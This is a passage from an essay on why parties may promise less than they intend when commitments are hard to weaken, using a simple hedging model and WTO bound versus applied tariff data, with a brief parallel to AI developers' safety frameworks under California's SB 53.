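# Do parties promise less when promises are hard to take back? Tariff ceilings, climate pledges, company targets and AI safety frameworks

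## Why a party might promise less than it intends to do

Brazil has agreed with the other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade, to keep its import tariffs at or below ceilings that average 31.4 per cent. The tariffs it charged in 2025 averaged 12.0 per cent, according to the WTO's *Brazil* data page. The ceiling on a product is called its bound rate, and the tariff a country charges is called its applied rate. WTO law allows Brazil to lower its ceilings to the tariffs it charges, but on average the ceilings are more than 19 percentage points higher.

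A WTO member can lower its tariff ceiling freely, but it can raise the ceiling only by renegotiating with other members under Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, to rebalance the concessions each side made earlier (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). This is a one-way commitment, which a party may tighten freely but can loosen only with great difficulty or not at all. The rule that restricts loosening is a no-weakening rule. The overhang is the amount by which a party's conduct is better than its commitment requires. In trade, it is the bound tariff (the ceiling) minus the applied tariff (the rate actually charged). Some trade analysts prefer the term "tariff water", as in the CSIS explainer *Navigating through Tariff Waters*.

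Outsiders can observe an overhang more easily than its cause. One possible cause is under-pledging, or knowingly committing to less than one intends to do. Parties also over-pledge, committing to more than they later prove willing or able to do. A no-weakening rule does not always come with an overhang. The European Union is bound by the same treaty as Brazil, yet its bound and applied tariff averages are both 5.0 per cent, according to *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025), a statistical yearbook from the WTO, ITC and UNCTAD.

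Companies that build advanced AI now face a similar choice. In a safety framework, an AI developer says how it will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that expects trouble if it weakens its framework later has a reason to write a loose one at the start.

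### A simple model

Suppose that a party must choose a level of commitment, c, on a scale where a higher number means a stricter promise. (For tariffs, a higher c would be a lower ceiling.) The party does not yet know what level of conduct it will prefer when the promise falls due, because its costs or its politics may change in the meantime. Call that later preferred level x, and let F be its distribution, so that F(c) is the probability that x turns out no higher than c. Each unit promised earns the party b, perhaps in goodwill or in concessions from others. Each unit by which the promise exceeds x costs it k, whether it pays by doing more than it wants to, by negotiating its way out or by taking the penalty for a breach. The party chooses c to maximise

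b·c − k·E[max(c − x, 0)]

where E stands for the expected value.

To find the best promise, consider adding one more unit to it. The extra unit earns b for certain. It costs k only if x falls below c, which happens with probability F(c), so its expected cost is k·F(c). While c is low, that cost is small and the party gains by promising more. As c rises, so does the chance of a shortfall, and the party should stop at the point c* where the expected cost of the next unit equals its gain:

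F(c*) = b/k

The party should pick the promise that has a b/k probability of turning out too strict. Operations researchers know the same result from the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

Suppose b is 1 and x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 100, so its mean is 70. The table shows the best promise for several values of k, and for a narrower range of x around the same mean.

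| Range of x | k | Chance that the promise proves too strict (b/k) | Best promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 100 | 1.25 | 80% | 88 |
| 40 to 100 | 2 | 50% | 70 |
| 40 to 100 | 5 | 20% | 52 |
| 60 to 80 | 5 | 20% | 64 |

With k at 2, the party promises what it expects to want. A penalty for falling short therefore leads to under-pledging only if it is large enough. When the distribution is symmetric, as here, k must be more than twice b. With k at 5, the party promises 52, although it expects to do 70 on average. Promising 70 would add 18 units of benefit but raise the expected penalty from 6 to 37.5, reducing the party's net payoff from 46 to 32.5.

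A no-weakening rule works by raising k. Where promises are easy to weaken, k is low, and in the model the party promises too much. When k is 1.25, the best promise is 88, which will prove too strict four times out of five. The party over-pledges knowingly, because it gets the benefit now and expects to back out later with little penalty. If k drops below b, the best promise has no upper limit, because each further unit brings more benefit than any penalty it could lead to, and no one can infer from the promise what the party will do.

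Uncertainty about x pushes the promise away from the expected level, and the ratio of b to k determines the direction. A party that knew it would want 70 would promise 70 at any k above b. At k = 5, narrowing the range of x from 40–100 to 60–80 raises the promise from 52 to 64. At k = 1.25, the same change lowers it from 88 to 76.

In *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) give reasons for a government to pledge more and reasons to pledge less. An ambitious pledge may lead other states to match it, improve the government's reputation and please environmentally minded voters. But a government that misses its target has to answer to reviewers, political opponents, campaign groups and possibly the courts. Tørstad and Wiborg argue that a government unsure how far it can cut emissions should pledge cautiously, because it is sure to face scrutiny while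 the gains from ambition are uncertain. They call this prudence. In the model's terms, they are claiming that k is large relative to b, which uncertainty alone does not establish.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Many breaches bring a penalty whatever their size, such as a bad headline or a minimum fine. Adding a fixed penalty of 30 for any shortfall to the k = 5 case lowers the best promise from 52 to 46. A bigger problem for the prediction is that b may depend on k. A promise that a party can drop at will may earn little goodwill, and some governments want promises that are hard to drop because they wish to bind their successors or resist lobbies at home. Beshkar, Bond and Rho (2015), in *Tariff binding and overhang*, point to earlier theories of this type, by Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, in which governments always charge the full bound rate,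 so there is no overhang. Making a promise harder to weaken lowers it only if the penalty for a shortfall grows faster than the value of being believed.

### The freedom to tighten later

So far we have assumed that the party promises only once. In practice, most one-way commitments allow a party to promise more later, so it loses even less by starting low.

Take the same party, with b = 1 and k = 5 in each of two equal periods, and suppose that it learns x at the end of period one. If it can never revise its promise, it chooses 52 as before. If it can revise in both directions, it also opens with 52, and then matches its promise to x. But suppose it can only tighten. Should x turn out above the opening promise, the party raises its promise to x and has lost one period's benefit on the difference. Should x turn out below, it cannot go back, and it pays the penalty in both periods. Starting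 too low is a temporary mistake and starting too high a lasting one. The best opening promise now satisfies

F(c*) = b/(2k − b)

which comes to one ninth, and a promise of about 47. The one-way rule has had the same effect as raising k from 5 to 9 in the one-period model. A longer horizon strengthens it: over ten periods, with x again revealed after period one, the best opening promise is about 41.5, barely above the lowest level that the party could ever want.

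This version of the model also predicts that the party will tighten its promise once it has learned x, to about 70 on average. A weak first text that is steadily strengthened therefore fits the hedging explanation well, but one that never changes fits only if the uncertainty never goes away. That may be the case in trade, because a government that has learned how strongly its steelmakers lobby this year still does not know how strongly they will lobby in ten years. Beshkar and colleagues found the tariff ceilings essentially unchanged since 1995.

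Two parties that depend on each other may start low even without any uncertainty. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyses a game in which each of two players chooses a level of cooperation and can never reduce it. Cooperation lowers the payoff of the player who provides it and raises the other's. A player cannot cut back to punish a partner who does too little, and can only threaten to withhold the next increase. That threat works only while the player still has increases to give. The paper shows that in the efficient symmetric outcome cooperation rises gradually and, with smooth payoffs, levels off below the most efficient level however patient the players are. Promises start small and grow in steps, much as in the hedging model, but here the players know their own preferences.

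### High compliance and shallow promises

The party that promised 52 will keep its promise comfortably in four cases out of five. Anyone judging it by its record would think well of it but learn little about how it would behave if it had promised 70.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this difficulty about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were answering what they called the managerial school, a group of scholars that included Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. These scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. They concluded that governments should respond to breaches with consultation, technical help and openness, and rely less on punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the record of compliance but disputed the conclusion. States choose which treaties to make.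 If they avoid those they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary, whether or not it is.

They illustrated the point with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with little time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by playing easier music, so her count can't show whether the cuts did harm unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

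For treaties, the counterpart of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues called depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them by the same amount. As the cut deepens, the one-off gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of mutual compliance, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment to deter cheating. A cut of 5 per cent can be sustained if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. With permanent retaliation and an interest rate of 5 per cent, the deepest sustainable cut is about 37 per cent.

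Downs and colleagues' historical evidence is more mixed than the theory. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels, and its successor, SALT II, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Polluters had made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. In trade, commitments deepened and enforcement grew with them. The WTO replaced a system in which the accused country could veto retaliation with one in which retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. The ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s had no such enforcement, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. Yet the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was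 disappearing, and with it the baseline for measuring the cuts, so the cuts may have been shallower than they seem. That is plausible, but it also shows how much their argument depends on an estimate of what states would otherwise have done, and they conceded that their measures of depth were crude.

Their argument supports the suspicion that a good record may reflect an easy promise, but it does not show that the party hedged. A government that always intended to charge 12 per cent and binds itself at 12 per cent has made a shallow commitment with no overhang. On enforcement, their theory predicts the opposite of the simple model, where a higher k leads to a lower promise. The results differ because the simple model penalises only the party making the promise, while the penalty in a reciprocal treaty also holds the other side to its word, which makes the bargain worth more and can support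 deeper promises from both. A no-weakening rule that applies to one party, with no promise in return, only discourages deeper promises.

### Other causes of an overhang

Several explanations compete with hedging, and each leaves somewhat different traces.

A party may promise less than it intends to do so that it has something to bargain with. A country that expects another round of trade talks can keep its tariff ceilings high and later lower them in exchange for concessions. If so, the gap between its ceilings and its actual tariffs should be largest on the products its partners care about, and should shrink when they offer something in return. But a country that keeps the gap as a hedge would also want something in return for giving it up, so such an exchange does not show which motive the country had. Whether it uses the gap is better evidence. A hedging country will sometimes raise its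 tariffs towards the ceiling when pressure rises, while a country that keeps the gap only for bargaining has no reason to. Beshkar and colleagues observed tariffs moving up as well as down beneath unchanged ceilings, which is consistent with hedging.

The party's conduct may instead have improved after it made the promise, perhaps because a technology became cheaper or a new government liberalised trade for its own reasons. If its conduct matched the promise at signing and the gap opened only later, the party had left no slack. Later improvement cannot fully explain a gap that already existed at signing, and on most tariff lines the WTO gap existed immediately after the 1995 agreement. Cases where a party foresaw the improvement but left it out of the promise are harder to identify, because only forecasts or internal plans from the time can reveal them.

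Poor information is harder to separate from hedging, because hedging also requires uncertainty. A party that is merely guessing will promise too much about as often as too little, so across many promises the shortfalls should roughly balance the overhangs, whereas a hedger promises too little more often than too much. In the example with k = 5, conduct exceeds the promise four times as often as it falls short. A single promise cannot reveal this pattern, so detecting it requires a run of targets or a large group of similar parties, along with some check that the whole group did not benefit from the same luck.

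A party may also promise less out of indifference, because nobody asked for a tighter promise and it saw no point in offering one. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, notes in its account of the negotiating rules that developing countries had the option of "ceiling bindings" in the talks that created the WTO. Where a country could enter a ceiling without deriving it from the tariff it charged, the gap may reflect the procedure and its partners' lack of interest. Signs of indifference would include one round number across unrelated products and no bargaining over it. A hedger, by contrast, would have reason to leave more room where its future needs were less predictable. An observer cannot distinguish the two from the size of the gap alone, because b/k is small when a breach would badly hurt the party and equally small when the promise earns it almost nothing.

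Some parties hold back what they do as well as what they promise, as when a manager withholds effort to keep the next target low. This narrows the visible gap between promise and conduct, so a small gap does not prove that a party was candid.

Tests of hedging have to look for uncertainty and a commitment that is hard to leave. Beshkar and colleagues tested for uncertainty. They modelled governments that do not know in advance how much political pressure for protection they will face, and predicted looser ceilings where that pressure varies more. Politically unstable countries did have higher ceilings and larger overhangs, but the researchers acknowledged that their index of instability may also pick up countries where the pressure is stronger on average. Their model also differs from the one above in that its ceilings maximise the joint welfare of importer and exporter. Both sides would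 therefore choose some slack, and no party has to be concealing its intentions.

A test of the costly exit explanation would follow one party's promises on one subject as it becomes harder or easier to weaken them, for instance when a law starts to enforce promises that companies used to make voluntarily. A company that hedges should promise less in the enforceable text than it did in the voluntary one, while behaving about the same. Even then, the benefit of promising (b) may change along with how hard it is to weaken a promise (k), because a promise required by law probably earns less goodwill than a voluntary one. That would also lead the company to promise less.

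## How far WTO tariff ceilings lie above the tariffs charged, and why

Each WTO member lists its bound rates, product by product, in a schedule attached to the treaty. Below the ceiling, a government may charge what it likes and change the rate as often as it likes, so long as it charges all members the same. (This is the most-favoured-nation or MFN rule, which has exceptions, notably for free-trade areas.)

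According to the WTO's *India* profile, India's ceilings on cotton products average 110 per cent and reach 150 per cent, but in 2022 India charged no more than 30 per cent on any of these products. An importer therefore paid at most $300 in duty on $1,000 worth of a cotton product with a 150 per cent ceiling. The overhang on that product is at least 120 percentage points, and India could raise the duty to $1,500 without asking any other government or offering anything in return.

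To charge more than $1,500, India would have to raise the ceiling under Article XXVIII. It would have to negotiate with any member that had originally bargained for the ceiling and with the product's main supplier, and consult other members with a substantial interest in the trade. These members would normally expect lower tariffs on other products as compensation. If the talks failed, India could raise the ceiling anyway, but the members concerned would have six months to withdraw concessions of roughly equal value. A member can therefore loosen a tariff commitment, but it has to grant concessions or lose them, and these grow with the amount of trade at stake. A member can also exceed a ceiling without renegotiating it, by using trade remedies such as anti-dumping duties.

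### The size of the gap

The table shows the averages for six members in the 2025 yearbook from WTO, ITC and UNCTAD. The applied rates are those of 2024.

| Member | Products with a ceiling (%) | Average bound rate (%) | Average applied rate (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 74.3 | 50.8 | 16.2 | 34.6 |
| Mexico | 100 | 36.2 | 7.4 | 28.8 |
| Brazil | 100 | 31.4 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
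| China | 100 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| United States | almost 100 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| European Union | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

India's bound and applied averages cover different products. India has no ceiling on about a quarter of its products, which the bound average leaves out and the applied average includes. The comparison is cleaner for farm goods, because India has a ceiling on all of them. Those ceilings average 113.1 per cent, and the tariffs charged averaged 39.6 per cent in 2022. The table predates the American tariff increases of 2025. Brotto, Exton and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology Note for the WTO-IMF Tariff Tracker*, describe an exceptionally high number of tariff changes around the world in recent years.

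Wide gaps are common among developing countries. Lorz and Thede (2020), in *Tariff Overhang and Aid*, calculated that between 2005 and 2013 the average gap was 30.7 percentage points in developing countries and 6.0 points in developed ones. Bown (2016), in *What's Left for the WTO?*, counted 45 members whose ceilings were on average more than 15 points above their tariffs. They could have raised those tariffs by an average of 400 per cent without compensating anyone. Some rich countries have wide gaps too. Norway's ceilings average 22.2 per cent and its tariffs 4.4 per cent.

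The largest importers have little room between the tariffs they charge and their ceilings. According to Beshkar and colleagues, 108 members in 2007 charged tariffs below the ceiling on 53 per cent of their tariff lines and exactly at it on 15 per cent, while 29 per cent of lines had no ceiling. But the lines at the ceiling accounted for 51 per cent of imports. Five members had more than 90 per cent of their lines at the ceiling, while the median member had 5 per cent.

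### How the gaps arose

The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, ran from 1986 to 1994. During the round, the share of developing countries' tariff lines with a ceiling rose from 21 to 73 per cent. For many of these countries, the concession was to accept any ceiling at all, and the option of "ceiling bindings" let them choose its level.

Some countries set nearly the same ceiling for every product. Bolivia has a ceiling on every product, but uses only two rates, which average 40.0 per cent. Its applied tariffs take nine values and average 11.8 per cent, though the highest is also 40 per cent. Chile's ceilings also vary little and average 25.1 per cent, but it charges no more than 6 per cent on any product.

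In agriculture, governments had long relied on import quotas and similar barriers. The Uruguay Round required them to convert these into tariffs, which was called tariffication. A government compared a product's domestic price with the world price and expressed the difference as a percentage of the world price. If wheat cost 150 at home and 100 abroad, the quota was equivalent to a tariff of 50 per cent. But governments did the calculations themselves, using prices from 1986 to 1988, when world prices were low. With a world price of 75, the same wheat would yield a tariff of 100 per cent. Developed countries then had to cut their farm tariffs by an average of 36 per cent. A cut of that size would leave the wheat ceiling at 64 per cent, still above the 50 per cent calculated at the higher world price. Critics called this inflation of ceilings "dirty tariffication". It produces an overhang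 only where the government later charges less than the ceiling.

Most of the gaps between ceilings and applied tariffs were there from the start. In 1996, the applied tariff was already below the ceiling on 69 per cent of the more than 92,000 tariff lines that Beshkar and colleagues examined for the WTO's original members. In their larger sample for 2007, this was true of about 74 per cent of the lines that had a ceiling. The two samples cover different countries, so the difference is only a rough guide to the change. The 1996 figure may understate the slack in the agreement, because governments had five to ten years to bring their higher tariffs down to the new ceilings.

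These percentages are the shares of tariff lines with a gap, and they don't measure how much the gaps widened later. India's average applied tariff fell from 18.1 per cent in 2022 to 16.2 per cent in 2024 while its average ceiling stayed at 50.8 per cent, which widened the gap by almost two percentage points.

A gap that existed in 1996 could also have opened during the negotiations. For farm products without a ceiling, the rules took the tariff of September 1986 as the starting point for cuts. Brazil and several other Latin American countries lowered their tariffs sharply between then and 1994. A ceiling based on the old tariff would therefore have been well above the tariff charged by the time they signed, even if nobody had planned this in 1986. But current tariffs were easy to observe, and Beshkar and colleagues point out that lowering the ceilings to match them would have taken little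 negotiation, so we still need to explain why governments chose not to.

### Discipline against flexibility

Beshkar and colleagues explain the gap as a compromise. A tariff in a large importing country lowers the price that foreign exporters receive, so part of its cost falls on other countries. Exporters therefore want low ceilings, but governments want room to respond to unpredictable pressure for protection at home.

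In the model, the importing government values a dollar of profit in the protected industry at 1 + θ dollars. The political weight θ varies unpredictably, and foreign governments cannot observe it. Two other quantities matter. The country's import market power, ω, measures how far it can push down the price that foreigners receive. The domestic cost of protection, η, is higher when buyers respond strongly to prices and when imports are large relative to domestic production. Left to itself, the government would charge a tariff of

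(ηω + θ) / (η − θ)

while the tariff that is best for importer and exporter together is

θ / (η − θ)

The government's preferred tariff is higher because the government ignores the harm to exporters. An agreement that allowed a higher tariff whenever the pressure θ was high would not work, since the government could always claim that the pressure was severe. A ceiling avoids this problem. The government charges its preferred tariff or the ceiling, whichever is lower.

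The best ceiling, T, satisfies

η × T / (1 + T) = the average of θ in the cases where the ceiling binds

The left side is the economic loss from giving the protected industry another dollar of profit by raising the ceiling. The right side is the extra political value of that dollar, averaged over the cases in which political pressure is high enough for the ceiling to limit the tariff.

If η is 2 and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the solutions for three levels of market power are as follows.

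| Market power (ω) | Tariffs the government might want | Best ceiling | Chance that the tariff is at the ceiling | Average overhang (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% to 40% | 26.7% | 32% | 7.9 |
| 0.10 | 10% to 47% | 20.0% | 67% | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 15% to 53% | 14.3% | 100% | 0 |

As a country's market power rises, it wants higher tariffs but the agreement sets it a lower ceiling, so the overhang shrinks. Above a certain level of market power, any slack would harm exporters too much to be worthwhile, so the government always charges the ceiling.

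The high ceiling is a hedge against uncertainty about θ. If θ ranges only from 0.15 to 0.35, with the same average as before, the best ceiling for the country with market power of 0.05 falls from 26.7 to 15.2 per cent.

To test the model, Beshkar and colleagues compared the ceilings and tariffs of the 108 members in 2007, in more than 4,000 product categories for each member. They chose that year because nearly all the original members had finished phasing in their commitments and the financial crisis had not yet disturbed tariffs. They measured market power by a country's share of world imports of a product and, separately, by estimates of how strongly foreign supply responds to price. Because a high tariff itself reduces imports, they also ran versions of the test using factors that the tariff on a single product could not easily change, such as whether the product is differentiated or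 a standard commodity.

The results on market power match the prediction. An import share at the 75th percentile rather than the median is associated with a ceiling about 4.4 percentage points lower, or 15 per cent of the average ceiling, and with a smaller overhang. On tariff lines where the tariff had always been at the ceiling, market power made no detectable difference to the ceiling, as the model implies for countries that should have no slack. The overall relationship between market power and ceilings held after controlling for several other influences on negotiations.

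The evidence on uncertainty matters more for the hedging explanation, but it is weaker. No good measure of political pressure on each industry exists across countries, so the researchers used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of political instability, which runs from 0 to 10. Each additional point on the index is associated with a ceiling about 4 percentage points higher and an overhang about 2.6 percentage points larger. But when they split the sample by level of development, the effect on ceilings was 8.4 percentage points per index point among 23 developed countries and only 1.0 among 74 developing ones, where it was not statistically significant. The effect on the overhang was not significant in either group.

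So the direct test does not support the uncertainty explanation among the countries that have most of the overhang, although the index is crude and could miss a real effect. In a separate regression across countries, those with less stable governments had fewer tariffs at the ceiling, even after controlling for income per head. Still, part of the result for the whole sample may come from differences between rich and poor countries that have little to do with political volatility.

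### Negotiating costs, aid and lobbying

The finding on market power fits another explanation almost as well. Alessandro Nicita, Marcelo Olarreaga and Peri Silva assume that negotiating over each product has a fixed cost, so exporters negotiate only where the importing country has enough market power to hurt them. Elsewhere the importer chooses its own ceiling without bargaining. This is a more precise version of the indifference explanation, and it also predicts the widest gaps in small markets.

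Beshkar and Lee (2017), in *How Do Terms-of-Trade Effects Matter for Trade Agreements?*, replied that these loose ceilings cannot be arbitrary, because they too fall steadily as market power rises. This is a good objection to the claim that importers choose the ceilings at random, but a weaker one to the milder claim that exporters press harder for a low ceiling the more they stand to lose, while the importer has no particular plan for the slack it keeps.

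Beshkar and Lee also considered free riding. Under the MFN rule, when one exporting country negotiates a tariff cut, all the others benefit, so small exporters may leave the bargaining to someone else. Rodney Ludema and Anna Maria Mayda had proposed this as a reason negotiated tariffs stay high when imports come from many countries. In Beshkar and Lee's combined model, overhang appears when the importer's market power is low or when free riding is severe. The importer still wants slack because of uncertainty, but weak pressure from exporters makes the ceiling higher than it would be if they all took part. Two countries with the same political risks could therefore have different overhangs because one buys from a single large supplier and the other from twenty small ones.

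Lorz and Thede see the gap as leverage. In their model, a rich country pays aid to a poor one, which in return keeps its tariff below the ceiling. If the aid stops, the poor country raises its tariff to the ceiling, so the rich country keeps paying only if

discounted loss from the higher tariff ≥ aid payment

Suppose each percentage point of tariff costs the rich country $2 million a year, and it discounts next year's losses by a tenth. To support $18 million of annual aid, the ceiling must be at least 10 points above the tariff. If there is no gap between them, the poor country cannot threaten to raise its tariff, and the aid stops. The ceiling should not be too high either, because the aid arrangement may never come about, and the poor country would then charge the ceiling rate.

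Their evidence comes from developing countries that received aid, and it fits the theory. Among 87 that took part in the Uruguay Round, those that received 1 per cent more aid from 1992 to 1994 had ceilings 0.5 to 0.6 per cent higher, after allowing for the size of the economy and whether import-competing industries had trade associations. Applied tariffs were about 0.4 per cent lower for each additional 1 per cent of aid in the preferred estimates.

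However, the result for ceilings is only an association. In that regression, the coefficient on aid is positive and the coefficient on GDP is negative and nearly as large, so ceilings are higher roughly where aid is larger relative to the economy. Countries that depend heavily on aid differ from others in many ways, including how hard exporters bargain with them. Several cases in which a donor cut its aid and the recipient then raised its tariffs towards the ceiling would be more convincing evidence.

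If Lorz and Thede are right, a government with a low applied tariff would prefer to charge more but keeps it low as part of a deal. In the model of Beshkar and colleagues, a government below its ceiling is already charging what it wants. Research on applied tariffs has not settled which account is more accurate. Nicita and colleagues found that where the overhang is small, countries with more market power charge less, which they took as a sign of cooperation. Beshkar and Lee attributed the same pattern to tighter ceilings in those sectors. Bown found evidence that countries with large overhangs use their market power when they set tariffs, which suggests that they pursue their own interests below their ceilings.

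Domestic politics can also raise or lower tariffs that stay below an unchanged ceiling. In *Domestic political competition and pro-cyclical import protection*, Lake and Linask (2016) note that developing countries tend to raise tariffs in booms and lower them in recessions, and they explain this by competition between lobbies. In their account, industries that compete with imports have captured the government and want high tariffs, while exporters and firms that use imported parts want low ones. Firms give up less by lobbying in a recession, so the low-tariff side becomes a bigger threat and the protected industries concede a cut.

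If Lake and Linask are right, developing countries use the slack mostly in good times. This complicates the most intuitive version of the hedge, in which a government keeps slack to protect its industries in bad times. The finding is compatible with Beshkar and colleagues' model, where θ can rise for any reason, but it means that tariff changes beneath a ceiling are weak evidence that the government wanted the ceiling high as protection against a crisis.

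### How much of the overhang is a hedge

None of these studies separates the part of the overhang that is a hedge from the rest, and the available data may be insufficient to do so. Under the hedging explanation, a country with almost no market power should have a ceiling at about the highest tariff it would ever want. Any higher ceiling would do equally well, because the country would never charge that much and its tariffs hardly affect foreigners. A small importer's ceiling of 100 per cent could therefore include a hedge against someday wanting a 40 per cent tariff, plus another 60 percentage points that nobody bothered to remove.

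Bolivia's near-uniform ceiling of 40 per cent equals its highest applied tariff, so Bolivia seems to have set a single limit high enough for the product it most wants to protect. Chile's ceilings, by contrast, average about 25 per cent, more than four times the highest tariff it charges. Chile may want room to raise tariffs if it returns to protectionism, but nothing in its current tariffs suggests that it needs so much.

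Another difficulty is that Article XXVIII applies to every WTO member, so comparing members can show whether more uncertain governments choose looser ceilings, but not how ceilings would change if they were easier to raise. Comparing products comes closest to testing that. The largest importers left themselves the least room, even though renegotiation is harder where more trade is at stake. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the difficulty of renegotiating were the main influence. Their partners probably offered them more for a tight ceiling, which outweighed the difficulty of raising it later.

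Hedging is therefore a plausible reason governments kept some slack in 1995, and the research supports it as one cause among several. But the size of the gaps seems to have depended at least as much on how hard other countries pushed to close them, so an overhang of 20 or 30 percentage points is not a reliable measure of how much a government feared being unable to change its mind.

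## What loose tariff ceilings still achieve, and when countries accept tight ones

Most of India's ceilings are so far above its tariffs that they don't affect what importers pay today. They may still benefit exporters if they rule out tariffs that India would otherwise charge in the future.

Suppose a firm must spend $50,000 on certification and a sales network before it can sell in a foreign country. At the current tariff of 10 per cent, it would earn $60,000 before subtracting that outlay. But there is a one in four chance that a new government will want a tariff of 60 per cent, at which the firm would earn nothing. Its expected earnings are $45,000, less than the outlay, so it stays out. If a ceiling held the tariff to 30 per cent, the firm would still earn $30,000 under the new government. Its expected earnings would rise to $52,500 and it would enter, even though the ceiling is three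 times the current tariff. A ceiling of 60 per cent or more would make no difference.

Exporters do seem to respond to ceilings in this way. *Exporting under trade policy uncertainty* (Handley, 2014) used product-level data on Australian imports and found that WTO commitments led more exporters to enter the market. Entry was higher for products with a smaller gap between ceiling and tariff. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimated that China's entry into the WTO in 2001 reduced the threat of a trade war with the United States, which can account for over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to America from 2000 to 2005. That effect is large, but it shows the value of a tight promise, because American ceilings left almost no room for increases.

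### How far a loose ceiling restrains tariffs

A loose ceiling could reassure exporters without changing what governments do. *The Value of Bindings*, a WTO working paper by Bacchetta and Piermartini (2011), tested whether loose ceilings affect government behavior, using tariff data from 119 countries between 1996 and 2009, though with many gaps. They grouped products by the distance between ceiling and tariff, and calculated how often governments raised or cut the tariff from one year to the next.

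| Gap between ceiling and tariff (percentage points) | Tariffs raised (%) | Tariffs cut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 1.4 | 17.5 |
| 5 to 10 | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| 10 to 20 | 4.6 | 16.0 |
| 20 to 30 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| 30 to 40 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Over 40 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| No ceiling | 3.6 | 9.3 |

Governments seldom raised tariffs that were within 5 points of the ceiling, partly because a tariff already at its ceiling has no room to rise. They cut these tariffs often, probably in part because many ceilings were still coming down in those years. With gaps of 5 to 30 points, increases were more common, but cuts were still at least twice as frequent. With gaps above 30 points, increases and cuts were almost equally common, and Bacchetta and Piermartini concluded that the ceiling had largely lost its restraining effect.

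The last row counts against the claim that ceilings restrain governments at all. Governments raised 3.6 per cent of the tariffs that had no ceiling and 4.1 per cent of those that had one. But in a regression that allowed for economic growth, lobbying pressure and other factors, Bacchetta and Piermartini found that a ceiling made an increase less likely. The evidence that ceilings restrain governments therefore depends on these adjustments. One possible explanation for the raw figures is that governments choose to negotiate ceilings on the products whose tariffs vary most, so the products without ceilings would have had fairly stable tariffs anyway.

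*Trade Policy Uncertainty and the WTO* (Groppo and Piermartini, 2014) used better data. The WTO's database lists only the final ceilings, but many were lowered in steps. Brazil's ceiling on one kind of tuna, for example, fell from 55 to 35 per cent between 1995 and 1999. Groppo and Piermartini reconstructed the ceiling in force each year from 1996 to 2011 and estimated how it affected the chance of a tariff increase, controlling for import surges, the country's market power and differences between countries, years and industries. They then replaced the ceilings in the model with the prohibitive tariff, the rate at which imports would stop. This raised the chance that a government would increase a given tariff in a given year by 9.5 percentage points, or by 11.4 and 16.4 points under two other measures of the room to raise tariffs. Governments in the data raised about 3.4 per cent of their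 tariffs in an average year, so even the lowest estimate implies that increases would be several times as common without ceilings.

A follow-up, *How WTO Commitments Tame Uncertainty* (Jakubik and Piermartini, 2019), looked only at products in 129 WTO members whose tariffs were below the ceiling and whose imports had risen. It estimates that the chance of a tariff increase is 1.6 per cent under average conditions and would be 7 per cent, about 4.5 times as high, without ceilings. But the higher figure comes from extending the estimated curve from an average gap of 23 points to one of 159 points, far outside almost all of the data. Within the observed range, the effect is modest. Doubling the gap from 23 to 46 points raises the chance of an increase from 1.6 to 2.0 per cent. I put more weight on this smaller effect than on the 4.5-fold one, because governments did not raise tariffs unusually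 often on products that actually had no ceiling.

Tariff increases may also be more common where the gap is wide because governments negotiated room where they expected to need it. The hedging explanation predicts this, but it makes the effect of the ceilings themselves harder to estimate. Jakubik and Piermartini tried to separate hedging from the effect of ceilings by studying 24 countries that joined the WTO after the Uruguay Round and had little say over their own ceilings. The link between wide gaps and tariff increases was about as strong in those countries, which suggests that the ceilings themselves restrain tariffs and that the correlation is weak evidence of hedging. They also argue that the founding members had little influence over their ceilings, but this is hard to reconcile with the freedom many developing countries had to choose theirs.

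### How much of the room governments use

Governments leave most of the room under their tariff ceilings unused. From 1997 to 2011, the average WTO member raised 126 of its 5,764 tariffs a year, according to Jakubik and Piermartini.

The financial crisis of 2008 tested this restraint. About a third of world imports that year had either no ceiling or one more than 5 points above the tariff. Between 2007 and 2008, tariff increases outnumbered cuts for the only time in Bacchetta and Piermartini's data, but only by 10,549 to 10,214. Governments raised about 3 per cent of the nearly 346,000 tariffs in the sample, compared with more than 12 per cent between 1998 and 1999, although the two samples cover different countries. The figures for 2008 to 2009 cover only 24 countries, which raised fewer than 1 per cent of their tariffs. Groppo and Piermartini report that the import restrictions G20 economies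 introduced from October 2008 to October 2014 covered about 4 per cent of world imports.

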